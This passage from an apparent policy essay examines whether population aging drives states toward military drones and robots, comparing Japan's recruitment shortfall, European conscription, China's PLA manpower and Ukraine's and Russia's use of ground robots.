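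The total still fell by about 2,500 that year, because more people left than joined. The ministry calculates that if 2024 recruitment and departure rates continued, the forces would have about 180,000 people in 2035 and 130,000 in 2045. It calls this a mechanical projection that leaves out the effect of the pay rises. The recruiting pool, people aged 18 to 32, will shrink by only 11 percent by 2035, while the projected force shrinks by about 18 percent. The forces lost 14,800 people between fiscal 2020 and 2025, and ten more years at that pace would leave about 188,000. Most of the projected loss by 2035 would therefore happen even if the recruiting pool stopped shrinking. After 2035 the size of the pool matters much more, because it falls by another sixth in ten years.

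### The bar on conscription

Article 18 of the Japanese constitution forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The government said in 1980 that conscription would violate this article and Article 13, which protects individual liberty, and later governments have kept that interpretation.

The wording of Japan's constitutional ban on involuntary servitude does not settle whether conscription is lawful. The US Constitution's Thirteenth Amendment contains a very similar ban, and in 1918 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not prevent a draft. A Japanese government could adopt the same view. In 2014 the cabinet loosened its reading of Article 9, which renounces war, after decades of insisting on a stricter one. But Shinzo Abe, the prime minister who made that change, maintained that no reinterpretation could make conscription lawful.

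Public opinion protects the ban at least as well as the text does. In the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, only about 13 percent of Japanese respondents said they were willing to fight for their country, the lowest share in any country surveyed, although a much larger share were undecided.

The ministry's other options would add too few people or have been ruled out. It wants women to make up 13 percent of the forces by March 2036, up from 9 percent. If the forces stay at their present size, that would mean about 8,700 more women, less than a third of the number needed to fill the empty posts. Women already make up 17.3 percent of new recruits, so the target looks achievable if they stay. Koizumi has ruled out recruiting foreigners, according to Japan Today's *Koizumi rejects proposal to recruit foreigners for Self-Defense Forces*.

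Japan's reserve offers little help. It consists mainly of former members of the regular forces, and only about four in ten of those who retire or complete their terms sign up. Japan has roughly 32,000 ordinary reservists and 3,900 who train for rapid call-up, so it could not quickly replace soldiers lost in a war.

### Removing empty posts

The ministry has drafted a plan to cut the army's authorized strength by 10,000, to 139,000, over ten years, according to *Japan to Cut GSDF Personnel by 10,000 in 10 Years* (2026). It concluded that recruitment was unlikely to improve dramatically given the falling birth rate, and it intends to use AI to work more efficiently.

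About 129,000 soldiers filled 86.5 percent of the posts in Japan's army in March 2026. Cutting the number of posts to 139,000 would raise that share to 93 percent and halve the shortage on paper, without adding any recruits or drones. Lianhe Zaobao quotes a lawmaker from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party who thought it unreasonable to cut posts just because they were empty and wanted better pay instead.

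The cut may also be too small. If the army shrank by the same proportion as the ministry projects for the whole military, it would have about 107,000 soldiers in 2035 and fill only 77 percent of the posts left after the cut.

The ministry hopes to free more soldiers for frontline units by reorganising headquarters. It will place the five regional armies under a single command and is considering merging the two that cover Tokyo and the northeast. Local governments may resist, because bases support their economies and help after disasters. The reform saves staff without any machines, and a country with plenty of recruits could do the same.

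### Drones for the coast and smaller crews at sea

Japan's main uncrewed program is SHIELD, short for Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense. It would use aerial, surface and underwater drones to find and attack ships approaching the coast. The government has allotted 100.1 billion yen (about $640 million) to uncrewed systems in fiscal 2026 and aims to establish SHIELD in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

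The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026) links the program to demography, saying that the declining population creates "an urgent need to build up unmanned defense capabilities". In its February paper, the ministry argued that better recruitment alone could not solve the problem and that it should also automate existing equipment and hand more work to contractors. These are among the clearest official statements of the third premise.

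Japan's spending on uncrewed systems is still modest. The defence ministry's budget summary (2026) puts spending on the defence build-up at 8.8 trillion yen for the year, about 88 times the allocation for uncrewed systems. That allocation may grow much larger under the next plan. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Zhang (2026) cites a Japanese news agency's report that the ministry is considering buying about 52,000 uncrewed systems over the five years from fiscal 2027.

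That target is part of a revision of Japan's three main security documents, which the government brought forward by several years. Brookings' *Japan's national security* attributes the early revision to Japan's worsening security environment since 2022. The government aims to finish the revision on 18 December 2026, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

Officials also give reasons for buying drones that are unrelated to the birth rate. ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026) lists lower costs, fewer casualties and cheaper air defence among the ministry's aims, and reports that drones "could also" make up for falling personnel numbers. According to The Strategist's *Japan is pushing hard on autonomous weapons* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi pointed to Ukraine when she called for preparations for new forms of warfare. China's growing navy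 would be a reason to buy coastal drones even if Japan had a high birth rate.

The largest drone purchase has a similar motive. The ministry wants 292.2 billion yen for 17 MQ-9B SeaGuardians, maritime relatives of the Reaper, in fiscal 2027. Shephard's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline* presents the budget as an answer to aging, but the ministry cited Chinese carrier operations and Chinese and Russian bomber flights as reasons for more surveillance of the Pacific. If Japan staffed these aircraft as the US Air Force staffs Reapers, the 17 would support about four round-the-clock patrols and need more than 400 people.

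New warships reduce the need for sailors more directly. The navy plans 12 new Sakura-class patrol ships with crews of about 30 each, according to Naval News' *Japan's Record FY2027 Budget Request* (2026). Together they would need about 360 sailors, fewer than two of the older Asagiri-class destroyers, which carry about 220 each. The Mogami-class frigates carry about 90, and the government has already funded six of the 12 planned frigates of an upgraded design. Some of the reduction in crew comes with a loss of capability, because a patrol ship can't do everything a destroyer does.

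Small crews have drawbacks. The US Navy designed its littoral combat ships for a core crew of 40 and later had to add sailors, partly because the original crews were exhausted. A small crew also has fewer people to fight fires and flooding after a missile hit. As with drones, automating navigation can reduce the number of people needed without letting software choose targets. The ministry's planned AI system, which would help commanders assess battles and choose targets, comes closer to giving software that role.

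### Europe's return to conscription

Germany's new military service law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, falls between volunteering and conscription. Men born in 2008 or later must complete a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and from July 2027 they must also have a medical examination. The questionnaire is optional for women. Nobody has to serve yet. Volunteers earn about €2,600 a month before tax, and the government hopes that pay and a personal letter will attract enough of them.

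Germany wants about 260,000 active troops and 200,000 reservists by 2035, compared with about 184,000 active troops at the end of 2025. If too few people volunteer, parliament can pass a further law to make service compulsory, possibly with a lottery to select who serves.

Germany's plan calls for about 38,000 short-term volunteers a year by 2030. If no women joined, the army would need the equivalent of 11 percent of the roughly 350,000 boys born in Germany in 2008. South Korea drafts eight in ten of its young men. Like Japan, Germany has enough young people for the army it wants, but too few of them want to join. In polls before the vote, most Germans favoured compulsory service but most people under 30 opposed it. Thousands of pupils skipped school to protest on the day parliament passed the law.

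Other European states have gone further, as the table shows. The age figures are approximate and refer to 2024.

| Country | Aged 65 or over | Military service | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29% | Volunteers only | 217,701 serving, 247,154 authorized |
| Italy | 24% | Volunteers only since 2005 | No general call-up |
| Croatia | 23% | Two months, compulsory for men, restored in 2026 | Up to 4,000 a year |
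| Germany | 22% | Volunteers, with compulsory registration of men | 260,000 active troops by 2035 |
| Latvia | 22% | Eleven months, compulsory for men, restored in 2023 | A few hundred in the first intake |
| Denmark | 21% | Eleven months from 2026, men and women | 6,500 a year by 2033 |
| Poland | 21% | Volunteers only | Training for 100,000 people a year by 2027 |

Croatia suspended conscription in 2008, but its parliament voted in October 2025 to bring it back as two months of basic training, with pay of about €1,100 a month. The army plans to train roughly a fifth of the approximately 18,000 men who turn 18 each year. Conscientious objectors do a longer period of civilian service.

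Latvia ended conscription in 2007 and restored it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Men can volunteer, and the state draws lots to fill any remaining places. Lithuania had brought back its draft in 2015, and Sweden followed in 2017, calling up women as well as men.

Denmark never abolished its draft, and it now requires women who turned 18 after 1 July 2025 to enter the lottery on the same terms as men. In recent years nearly all conscripts have been volunteers, with the lottery as a backup in case too few came forward. A draft can therefore work much like a volunteer system, though the threat of compulsion may still lead some people to volunteer so they can choose when and where to serve.

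Some European armies remain fully voluntary. The British armed forces had 183,410 people in April 2026, about 1,500 more than a year earlier but fewer than in 2023, according to Forces News' *Armed Forces recruitment improving, but all three services smaller* (2026). France began a voluntary ten-month service in 2026 with about 3,000 places and hopes to offer 50,000 by 2035.

### Europe's drones

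European governments are buying machines as well. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced in October 2025 that the country would spend €10 billion on drones over the following years. After about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, the European Commission proposed a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors to protect the European Union. The Commission aimed to have an initial version by the end of 2026 and a complete one by the end of 2027.

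NATO also plans to use ground robots on its eastern border. Thomas Lowin, a German general at the alliance, described the plans to the newspaper Welt am Sonntag in January 2026. Sensors, armed drones and robotic vehicles would confront an invader before any soldiers did, and people would still decide when to fire.

These officials mostly justify the machines by citing Russia's army and the lessons of Ukraine, and rarely mention falling births. Even so, Lowin's zone resembles South Korea's plan for its border, because it would let a small force cover a long frontier. Britain has chosen to rely more on equipment than on people. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised an army ten times more lethal, largely through drones, software and long-range weapons, but only a slight increase in regular soldiers, to 76,000.

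The Dutch defence ministry has come closest to the Japanese argument by presenting labour-saving technology, including uncrewed systems, as one answer to its many vacancies. In 2024 the Netherlands announced two support ships that would carry extra missiles for its frigates and need a crew of only about eight.

### Law, threat and willingness

Differences in aging do not explain why these countries chose differently. Latvia and Poland have similar shares of old people, and both border Russia and its ally Belarus, but only Latvia restored conscription. Poland has about 20 times as many people, so it can build a large army from volunteers. Croatia and Italy also have populations of similar age, but only Croatia brought back the draft.

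Law accounts for part of the difference. Germany's constitution explicitly allows the state to conscript men, and parliament suspended the draft in 2011 rather than abolishing it, so an ordinary law can revive it. But the constitution forbids forcing women to bear arms, and changing that would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Before introducing a draft, the Japanese government would have to abandon its position, held for more than 40 years, that conscription is unconstitutional.

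Geography affects what an army needs people for. An invading force would have to cross the sea to reach Japan, and missiles, ships and drones could attack it on the way. Latvia shares a land border with Russia and would need soldiers to hold ground within hours of an invasion.

Public willingness also matters, but it can change faster than a country's age structure. Sweden suspended its draft in 2010 and decided to restore it in 2017, after Russia had seized Crimea. Its population had hardly aged in that time.

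These comparisons weaken the claim that aging by itself leads states to buy machines, since several aging states have responded to threats by calling up more people. The comparisons are still consistent with a narrower claim that a state turns to machines when law or public opinion closes off other sources of soldiers. Japan fits this claim well, and its officials do cite the shortage of recruits. But Japan is also raising pay and recruiting women, and one country with several motives is not enough to establish a general rule.

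### Conscripts for the reserve

A defender of the third premise could answer that many of Europe's new conscripts will train briefly, go home and return only if there is a war. They will not fill the regular armies' empty posts, so their governments may still need machines for everyday work.

Croatia's draft does more to build a pool of trained men than to enlarge the active force. If 4,000 men a year serve two months each, an average of only about 670 are in uniform at a time, but after ten years up to 40,000 would have basic training. Finland does this on a larger scale. With a population of 5.6 million, it trains more than 20,000 conscripts a year and can expand to 280,000 troops in wartime.

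Denmark's reform instead calls up more conscripts for longer. When about 4,700 a year served four months, roughly 1,600 were in uniform at once. With 6,500 serving eleven months, the number would be about 6,000. They will spend about five months in basic training and six in operational service, doing work that the army would otherwise need professionals or machines to do.

Countries can also add drones and conscripts at the same time. Small drones need large teams, which conscription can provide cheaply. Germany is trying to add about 76,000 active troops while it spends billions on drones, so its drones will not replace soldiers overall. Japan is adding drones while it cuts 10,000 army posts, but about 20,000 army posts are already empty.

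Germany could provide a better test within a few years. If too few people volunteer and parliament refuses to make service compulsory, the government will have to choose between a smaller army and more labour-saving machines. It would then be in much the same position as Japan, except that it would still have the legal option of conscription.

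## China: a vast population and a drive for autonomous weapons

Japan's officials say they need drones because they cannot find enough recruits, but China is building such machines despite having plenty. Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is developing drone swarms, robotic infantry, underwater drones and systems that make decisions by themselves. China is therefore the hardest case to reconcile with the third premise, that states buy machines because they run short of people.

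China is aging fast. It had 7.9 million births in 2025, the fewest since records began in the 1950s, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). At that year's birth rates, 100 women would have 43 daughters and 18 granddaughters, the political economist Nicholas Eberstadt calculates in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *China's Coming Population Crash Scrambles the Global Balance of Power* (2026). But China still has 1.4 billion people, and its births in 2025 were almost four times the PLA's total membership of about two million.

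### How many recruits the PLA needs

War on the Rocks, an American defence website, estimated in 2020 that the PLA had about 450,000 officers and civilian cadres, 850,000 sergeants and 700,000 conscripts. Conscripts serve for two years, so the PLA needs roughly 400,000 new ones a year. The table assumes this number stays the same and that 53 percent of babies are boys. It ignores deaths before age 18.

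| Year of birth | Births | Turn 18 in | Share of cohort needed | Share of men needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 16.1 million | 2026 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2016 | 18.3 million | 2034 | 2.2% | 4% |
| 2019 | 14.7 million | 2037 | 2.7% | 5% |
| 2023 | 8.9 million | 2041 | 4.5% | 8% |
| 2025 | 7.9 million | 2043 | 5.1% | 10% |

China's pool of draft-age men is larger in 2034 than in 2026. It then almost halves between 2037 and 2043, a fall close to South Korea's in size and timing. South Korea already takes eight in ten of its young men and will run short, while China would need one in ten. If China drafted men at the South Korean rate and kept them for 18 months, yearly cohorts as small as the one born in 2025 would keep about five million conscripts in uniform at a time, two and a half times the size of the whole PLA.

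Poor health reduces the pool, but not by enough to matter. In one major city in 2018, 52.98 percent of candidates failed the medical examination, mostly because of poor eyesight or obesity, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Evolution of the PLA's Enlisted Force*. If the same share failed nationwide, the PLA would need about one in five of the fit men who turn 18 in 2043.

China sets each province a recruitment quota, but so many people volunteer that the provinces rarely force anyone to serve, according to Richter and Arostegui (2026) in *Filling the Ranks*, a report for the US Naval War College. They conclude that the Chinese navy has no trouble meeting its recruiting numbers. Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Population, Power, and Security*, expect aging to have little effect on the PLA's size or readiness in the near term, because the PLA needs few recruits and China has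 many unemployed young people.

The PLA has even shrunk by choice. In 2015 China announced that it would cut 300,000 troops, about half of them officers, although the cohorts then reaching service age were many times larger than the PLA needed. An army can evidently replace people with equipment even when it has no shortage of recruits.

### Why a shrinking population could still matter

Eberstadt expects that by 2050 the number of Chinese aged 15 to 64 will fall by a quarter or more, roughly 250 million people, and the number aged 18 to 23 will fall by more than half. Employers will compete harder for the young people who remain, but the PLA takes too few people to affect the labour market much. Sending all 700,000 conscripts home would add less than 0.1 percent to a working-age population that BOFIT puts at 851 million.

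A smaller workforce would hurt the PLA mainly by slowing the economy that pays for it. The government has already softened that effect by raising the retirement age, though the extra workers will be too old to enlist. RAND's *China's Retirement Reform and the 2035 Statutory Working-Age Window* (2026) estimates that the change will keep the number of people below retirement age roughly flat until the mid-2030s.

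Skilled recruits are already scarce. Richter and Arostegui found that recruiting is much harder in cities, and that the best science students usually have well-paid jobs waiting. RAND's *Can China Stop Its Demographic Slide?* (2026) concludes that the PLA will need fewer but better recruits than it does now, just as the best-qualified young people find better options.

By January 2024 the PLA was offering science and engineering graduates at least 56 benefits for enlisting, according to NBR's *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025). The benefits include bonus points in the civil service examination, priority when buying train tickets and a "glory plaque" for the family to display. The PLA hires sergeants straight from technical colleges as well. It also has trouble keeping graduates, because some feel that it does not make proper use of their expertise, War on the Rocks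 reports.

Autonomous weapons may worsen this shortage before they relieve it, because units with many robots need more technicians, and Chinese technology companies also want these workers and can pay them more.

The best-known argument about Chinese demography and war concerns **only children**. China's one-child policy ran from 1980 to 2015, and many of today's soldiers have no siblings. An only son may be the sole support of two parents and four grandparents, so his death could leave the family poor as well as bereaved. *One Child, One Soldier* (Ryan, 2026), by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, adds that such a death can end a family line. RSIS (2021), a Singaporean research school, reports that many families are reluctant to see their children pursue military careers. A government that feared the families' anger would want to risk machines instead of soldiers, however many young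 men it had.

At least 70 percent of Chinese soldiers, and 80 percent of combat troops, are usually said to come from one-child families. Ryan traces these figures to Liu Mingfu, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, who gave them more than a decade ago. They may be too high. In a study Ryan also cites, the American Enterprise Institute projects that nearly half of military-age men will be only children in 2050. Military service also appeals most to rural families, and most provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, so a rural soldier may have an older sister.

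Evidence that only children make worse soldiers is thin. In the South China Morning Post's *Soldiers of the one-child era*, one recruit said he had cried under his blanket every night in his first year. *One-child policy 'weakens China's military'* cites a complaint, carried by the state news agency Xinhua, that soldiers listened to music players while hiding on exercises. *Little Emperors*, an academic study that Ryan cites, found that people who grew up as only children because of the policy were less trusting, less competitive and less willing to take risks. But its participants were civilians in Beijing playing economic games, and China has not fought a war since 1979 that could show whether the result holds for soldiers.

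**Pay and pensions** will compete for the same money. China had about 21 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age in 2025, twice as many as in 2000, and Montoya and colleagues expect it to overtake the United States on this measure in 2036. Ifri's *Modernizing the People's Liberation Army* (2022) predicts that aging will put pressure on defence budgets and military wages, though not immediately. That would leave less money for machines, as in other aging countries.

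### Urbanski's case for Chinese machine power

Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on AI partnerships at Google Cloud and on military hardware at Airbus, gives demography a larger role. In *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (RUSI, 2026), he argues that if uncrewed systems do most of the fighting in the next conventional war, military power will be the ability to combine AI with robotics and build the resulting systems in huge numbers. He thinks China is ahead in this.

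Much of Urbanski's evidence concerns civilian industry. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and could withhold them from other countries' arms makers. Its leading AI models are cheap, anyone can download and modify them, and their developers have tuned them to run on limited hardware, which makes them suitable for weapons. He expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies. Combat robots would be four-legged robots, aircraft and boats, which may use the same motors, batteries and sensors as civilian machines.

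The robot count shows that China can manufacture at scale, but it does not measure military robots. Most robots in Chinese factories are fixed in place and do a single job such as sorting or assembly, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Cheung adds that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the best AI chips and some precision parts for robot joints. Urbanski acknowledges that AI robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks and that the United States leads in autonomy software.

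He writes that for Beijing, Moscow and Berlin, "machines that can fight are becoming a demographic necessity". For Germany he points to the lack of volunteers, and for Russia to 1.4 million dead and wounded. For China he gives only forecasts that by 2050 the workforce will shrink by at least a quarter and the population by 250 million. The UN projection that Eberstadt cites is for a population fall of just over 150 million. China's army needs one young man in twenty, so a fall of either size does not make machines a necessity.

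The rest of his argument does not depend on demography. If China can build fighting machines more cheaply than anyone else, it has a reason to fight with them whatever its birth rate. Mass production would also create pressure for autonomy. Urbanski cites an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could, if ordered, make nearly a billion armed drones a year. If the PLA used them as Ukraine does, with a team of four launching about one a day, it would need some 11 million people. It has two million, and no plausible rise in births would close that gap.

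### Doctrine, rivalry and inexperience

The PLA expects future wars to be "intelligentized", meaning that the whole force will use AI, from surveillance to command. Chinese theorists see this as the next stage after the mechanized warfare of the Second World War and the networked operations of the United States in the 1991 Gulf War, according to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*. American analysts were already describing the idea in 2017, as in the essay *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*. China had recorded 18.3 million births in 2016, and its population did not start to shrink until 2021. Planners could have foreseen the decline, since fertility had been too low to sustain the population since the early 1990s, but they had little reason to worry about finding enough soldiers.

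Foreign wars have kept up the pressure on China to develop autonomous weapons. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that the PLA is developing uncrewed systems based on what it has observed in Ukraine and the Middle East. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, called for faster adoption of AI and said that AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point", according to Liu (2026). Because the PLA is preparing to face the United States, it has to respond to American capabilities whether China's pool of potential recruits is growing or shrinking.

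Industrial policy gives the PLA more robots to buy. The government's "Made in China 2025" strategy put state money into robotics, and Cheung describes how this helped China to dominate the industry. Aging may have contributed indirectly. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* explains that manufacturers have used robots to offset rising labour costs, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that aging countries automate their factories. If a shortage of factory workers helped to build the robot industry that now supplies the army, then falling births led to military robots even though the army was not short of soldiers.

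China's lack of recent combat experience is another motive. RAND (2025) points out that good equipment does not guarantee success, citing the Qing dynasty, which had better warships than Japan in 1894 but lost the war. Some Chinese theorists see drones as a partial remedy. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* summarises an article in which they argue that large numbers of cheap drones can reduce the importance of qualities such as morale, because machines do not suffer fatigue or mental stress. This would be useful even to an army with unlimited recruits.

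### What Chinese military writers say about people and machines

Official writers usually describe machines as helpers. On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily said that AI must remain a tool under human judgment and that it lacks self-awareness, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). The theorists who favour masses of drones also wrote that people remain critical for strategic judgment and for responding to surprises. In *People's war principle drives PLA development*, published in the state newspaper China Daily on the PLA's anniversary, Zhang and Ma (2025) wrote that "people are the decisive force behind progress".

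Others put more weight on the technology. The military author Chai Shan wrote in September 2025 that the future form of air warfare is "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized", according to The Washington Times (2026). An earlier PLA Daily article, quoted in The Strategist's *China military watch*, predicted a "human–machine duality" whose effects on war would be hard to estimate.

These statements are weak evidence of how much control the PLA will leave to people. The Communist Party owns the newspapers, "people's war" is part of its ideology, and it wants soldiers who are politically reliable as well as technically able. So the Party's writers would praise the human factor whatever the PLA's engineers were building. China abstained in the UN's November 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, leaving its options open.

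China clearly intends to build such forces. In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi Jinping told the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces", as the translators of Zhang (2024), *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, note. Chinese sources also record worries about only children and a shortage of technical skill. The claim that falling births are driving the weapons programme comes mainly from outsiders, who make it cautiously. RAND's researchers write that workforce pressures might increase Chinese investment in AI and robotics. Montoya and colleagues partly attribute China's reliance on automation to labour shortages, but in a discussion of productivity and economic growth.

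Japan's defence ministry, by contrast, links population decline to autonomous systems in its planning papers. China's planning papers are secret, so Beijing may have the same motive without admitting it. If it does, the effect should be clearest after 2037, when the number of 18-year-olds starts to fall steeply and the PLA could begin cutting posts it can no longer fill with suitable recruits.

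## Russia and Ukraine: robots in a war short of soldiers

Russia and Ukraine are already fighting the kind of war China is preparing for, in which machines do much of the fighting. Both have few young men to send. Annual births fell from 2.5 million in 1987 to 1.2 million in 1999 in Russia, and from about 760,000 in 1987 to 376,000 in 2001 in Ukraine. Because the two armies use similar drones on the same battlefield, a difference in how they use robots is easier to trace to manpower than it would be between, say, Japan and Poland.

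### Drafted men and hired men

Ukraine drafts men from the age of 25, and its average soldier is over 40. Parliament voted to lower the draft age from 27 in May 2023, but President Volodymyr Zelensky did not sign the law until April 2024. The government then resisted American requests to lower the age to 18, partly because men in their early twenties belong to an unusually small generation and the country needs them to have children. Roughly 1.6 million boys were born in Ukraine between 2002 and 2008. Many now live abroad or under Russian occupation, but drafting even a quarter of the 1.6 million would add 400,000 soldiers. Low births have therefore worsened Ukraine's shortage of soldiers mainly by making the government reluctant to risk its young men.

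Many older men do not want to serve either. In May 2025 Zelensky said Ukraine was mobilizing 27,000 people a month. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defence minister, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, which is more than seven months' intake at the May 2025 rate. Another two million men were wanted for avoiding mobilization.

Russia mobilized 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of other men left the country. Since then the Kremlin has mostly hired its soldiers. Many Russians expected a second mobilization after the September 2026 elections, but the authorities have kept to creative and coercive recruiting, according to Eckel's *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers*.

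Russia is finding it harder to recruit soldiers. In *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (2026), the economist Janis Kluge estimates from regional budgets that 327,000 men signed contracts between January and November, 12 percent fewer than a year earlier. Over the same year, the average regional signing bonus rose by 31 percent to 1.68 million rubles (about $20,000). He expects recruitment to cost more than 1 trillion rubles in 2026, or about 2.8 million rubles ($34,000) per contract. Some of the men who signed were already in the army. In 2025, mobilized soldiers who switched to contracts made up 10 to 20 percent of new contract soldiers from Irkutsk region.

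Russia also recruits prisoners and foreigners. Convicts made up 17 percent of the Russian dead whom journalists had identified by January 2025, compared with 11 percent for mobilized men, according to The Moscow Times (2025). In September 2026 Saratov region created a signing bonus for recruits with criminal records and, on the same day, cut its payment to bereaved families from about $12,000 to $1,200 (Smart, 2026). Men from Central Asia, Nepal, Cuba and several African countries have signed contracts. North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to Russia's Kursk region in late 2024.

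Russia's recruiting has barely enlarged its force in Ukraine. Officials have reported about 1.87 million new contract soldiers and volunteers since the start of 2023, but Vladimir Putin has said for two years that 700,000 troops are in Ukraine, according to The Insider's *Russia reports recruiting 1.9 million troops since 2023* (2026). The recruiting totals may be inflated. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Invisible veterans* (2026) cites a cautious estimate that 1.5 to 1.6 million contract and mobilized soldiers had fought by May 2026, compared with the 2.5 million implied by official figures.

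Budget data support Putin's figure. In *The composition of Russian forces in Ukraine* (2026), Kluge estimates that Russia had about 723,000 troops in the war in 2025. He divides total state spending on soldiers' monthly war supplements by the amount each soldier receives, 158,000 rubles for a mobilized man and 15,000 for a contract soldier. The same data show that from mid-2023 to mid-2024 the state paid for up to 372,700 new contracts, but the number of contract soldiers grew by only 190,400. Up to 182,300 men, about 500 a day, therefore dropped off the payroll, most of them probably dead or too badly wounded to return.

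### Losses on both sides

Using death records that hackers had stolen from Russia's statistics agency, the exiled news outlets Meduza and Mediazona found that at least 490,000 Russian soldiers had died by late September 2026 (The Moscow Times, *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K*, 2026). Allowing for delays in registering deaths, they thought the true number could exceed 720,000. The records also show that war was the main recorded cause of death in 2025 for Russian men aged 18 to 24, an age group that Ukraine does not draft (Zoria, *Leaked data from Russia's statistics agency*, 2026).

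Estimates of Ukraine's dead vary even more. Zelensky said in July 2026 that about 50,000 soldiers had died on the battlefield and about 400,000 had been wounded, according to 24 Kanal's *Ukraine has lost about 50,000 soldiers on the battlefield* (2026). His figure leaves out many missing soldiers. Radio Svoboda's *Zelensky says Russian forces have lost about 700,000 killed* cites a February 2026 BBC figure of 200,000 dead and the UALosses project's list of nearly 100,000 killed and almost as many missing. If most of the missing are dead, the UALosses total roughly matches the BBC's.

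The table's lower Russian casualty figure and higher Ukrainian one come from a study reported in The Irish Times' *Troop casualties in Ukraine war top 2 million, study finds* (2026). The higher Russian figure is the Ukrainian General Staff's count, reported in The Kyiv Independent's *General Staff* (2026).

| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 145 million | About 41 million before the 2022 invasion, perhaps 30 million under government control now |
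| Main source of new soldiers | Paid contracts, about 1,000 a day in 2026 | Compulsory mobilization, about 900 a day in May 2025 |
| Ages | Contracts from 18, with the upper limit of 40 lifted in 2022 | Mobilization from 25 to 60, volunteers from 18 |
| Killed | 490,000 to more than 720,000 | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Killed and wounded | 1.4 to 1.56 million | 450,000 to about 600,000 |

If the BBC's figure is right, Ukraine has lost about five soldiers for every thousand people it had before the invasion, and Russia between three and five. Ukraine has fewer dead than Russia, but its losses are at least as heavy relative to its population.

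### The attack near Lyptsi

In December 2024 the commander of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade gave his drone units a week to organise a machine-only attack on a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), they rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points two days ahead. The units worried most about an early Russian strike, which could have set off the explosives on the ground robots and destroyed the whole force.

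The force of about 30 drones included ground robots with machine guns or explosive charges, large copters that dropped munitions, and FPV drones, one of which carried an assault rifle. The attack took an hour or two. One robot got stuck in the mud, but the Ukrainians lost none to jamming. Intercepted Russian messages showed panic among the defenders.

Each drone had its own pilot. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, about three per machine, counting planners and support staff. An infantry platoon of some 30 men might have attempted the same assault. Using robots kept soldiers out of that danger but required more people.

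Accounts of the attack have exaggerated what the machines did. The brigade's spokesperson first spoke of dozens of ground robots with machine guns, as Mappes, Evans and colleagues (2024) reported in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024*. A participant later mentioned only several. Severini writes that the machines set up a defensive perimeter, but the participant said that infantry moved in and secured the position as soon as the robots had finished.

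### Supplies and stretchers

Most ground robots carry supplies. Drones have made the land near the front so dangerous that soldiers call it the kill zone. It has grown from a few kilometres to as much as 15 to 20, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Ukrainian units have lost so many vehicles on supply and evacuation runs that they are short of pick-up trucks. The Insider's *Robots in arms* gives the difficulty of supplying the front as a main reason the use of ground robots grew rapidly in 2025, and the shortage of soldiers as an additional one.

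The November 2025 figure comes from Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026). The other figures are defence ministry counts of supply and evacuation missions, reported in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

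| Month | Ground robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| July 2026 | 19,969 |
| August 2026 | 25,136 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |
| November 2026 | 31,769 |

The November 2026 total equals about one trip a day per kilometre of a front more than 1,000 kilometres long. The number of units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, and by November 2026 almost every brigade had a robot company or battalion. In parts of the Pokrovsk sector, robots carried about 90 percent of supplies. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved more than 200 tonnes with them in one month, the same load as 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each, according to the Lowy Institute.

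Some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. In September 2025 the government announced that units would earn points for robot supply runs and could spend the points on equipment. This gave units a new reason to log every trip, although specialists verify the claims. The count also leaves out failures, since only successful missions earn points. One officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions four in five robots never arrive.

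Near Pokrovsk, the average supply robot survived two trips. Units avoid moving them by day because FPV drones spot them easily, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). At that rate, Ukraine's 203,000 robot missions between January and November would have used up some 100,000 robots. Ukraine had contracted for just over 22,000 by August, so robots elsewhere must last much longer.

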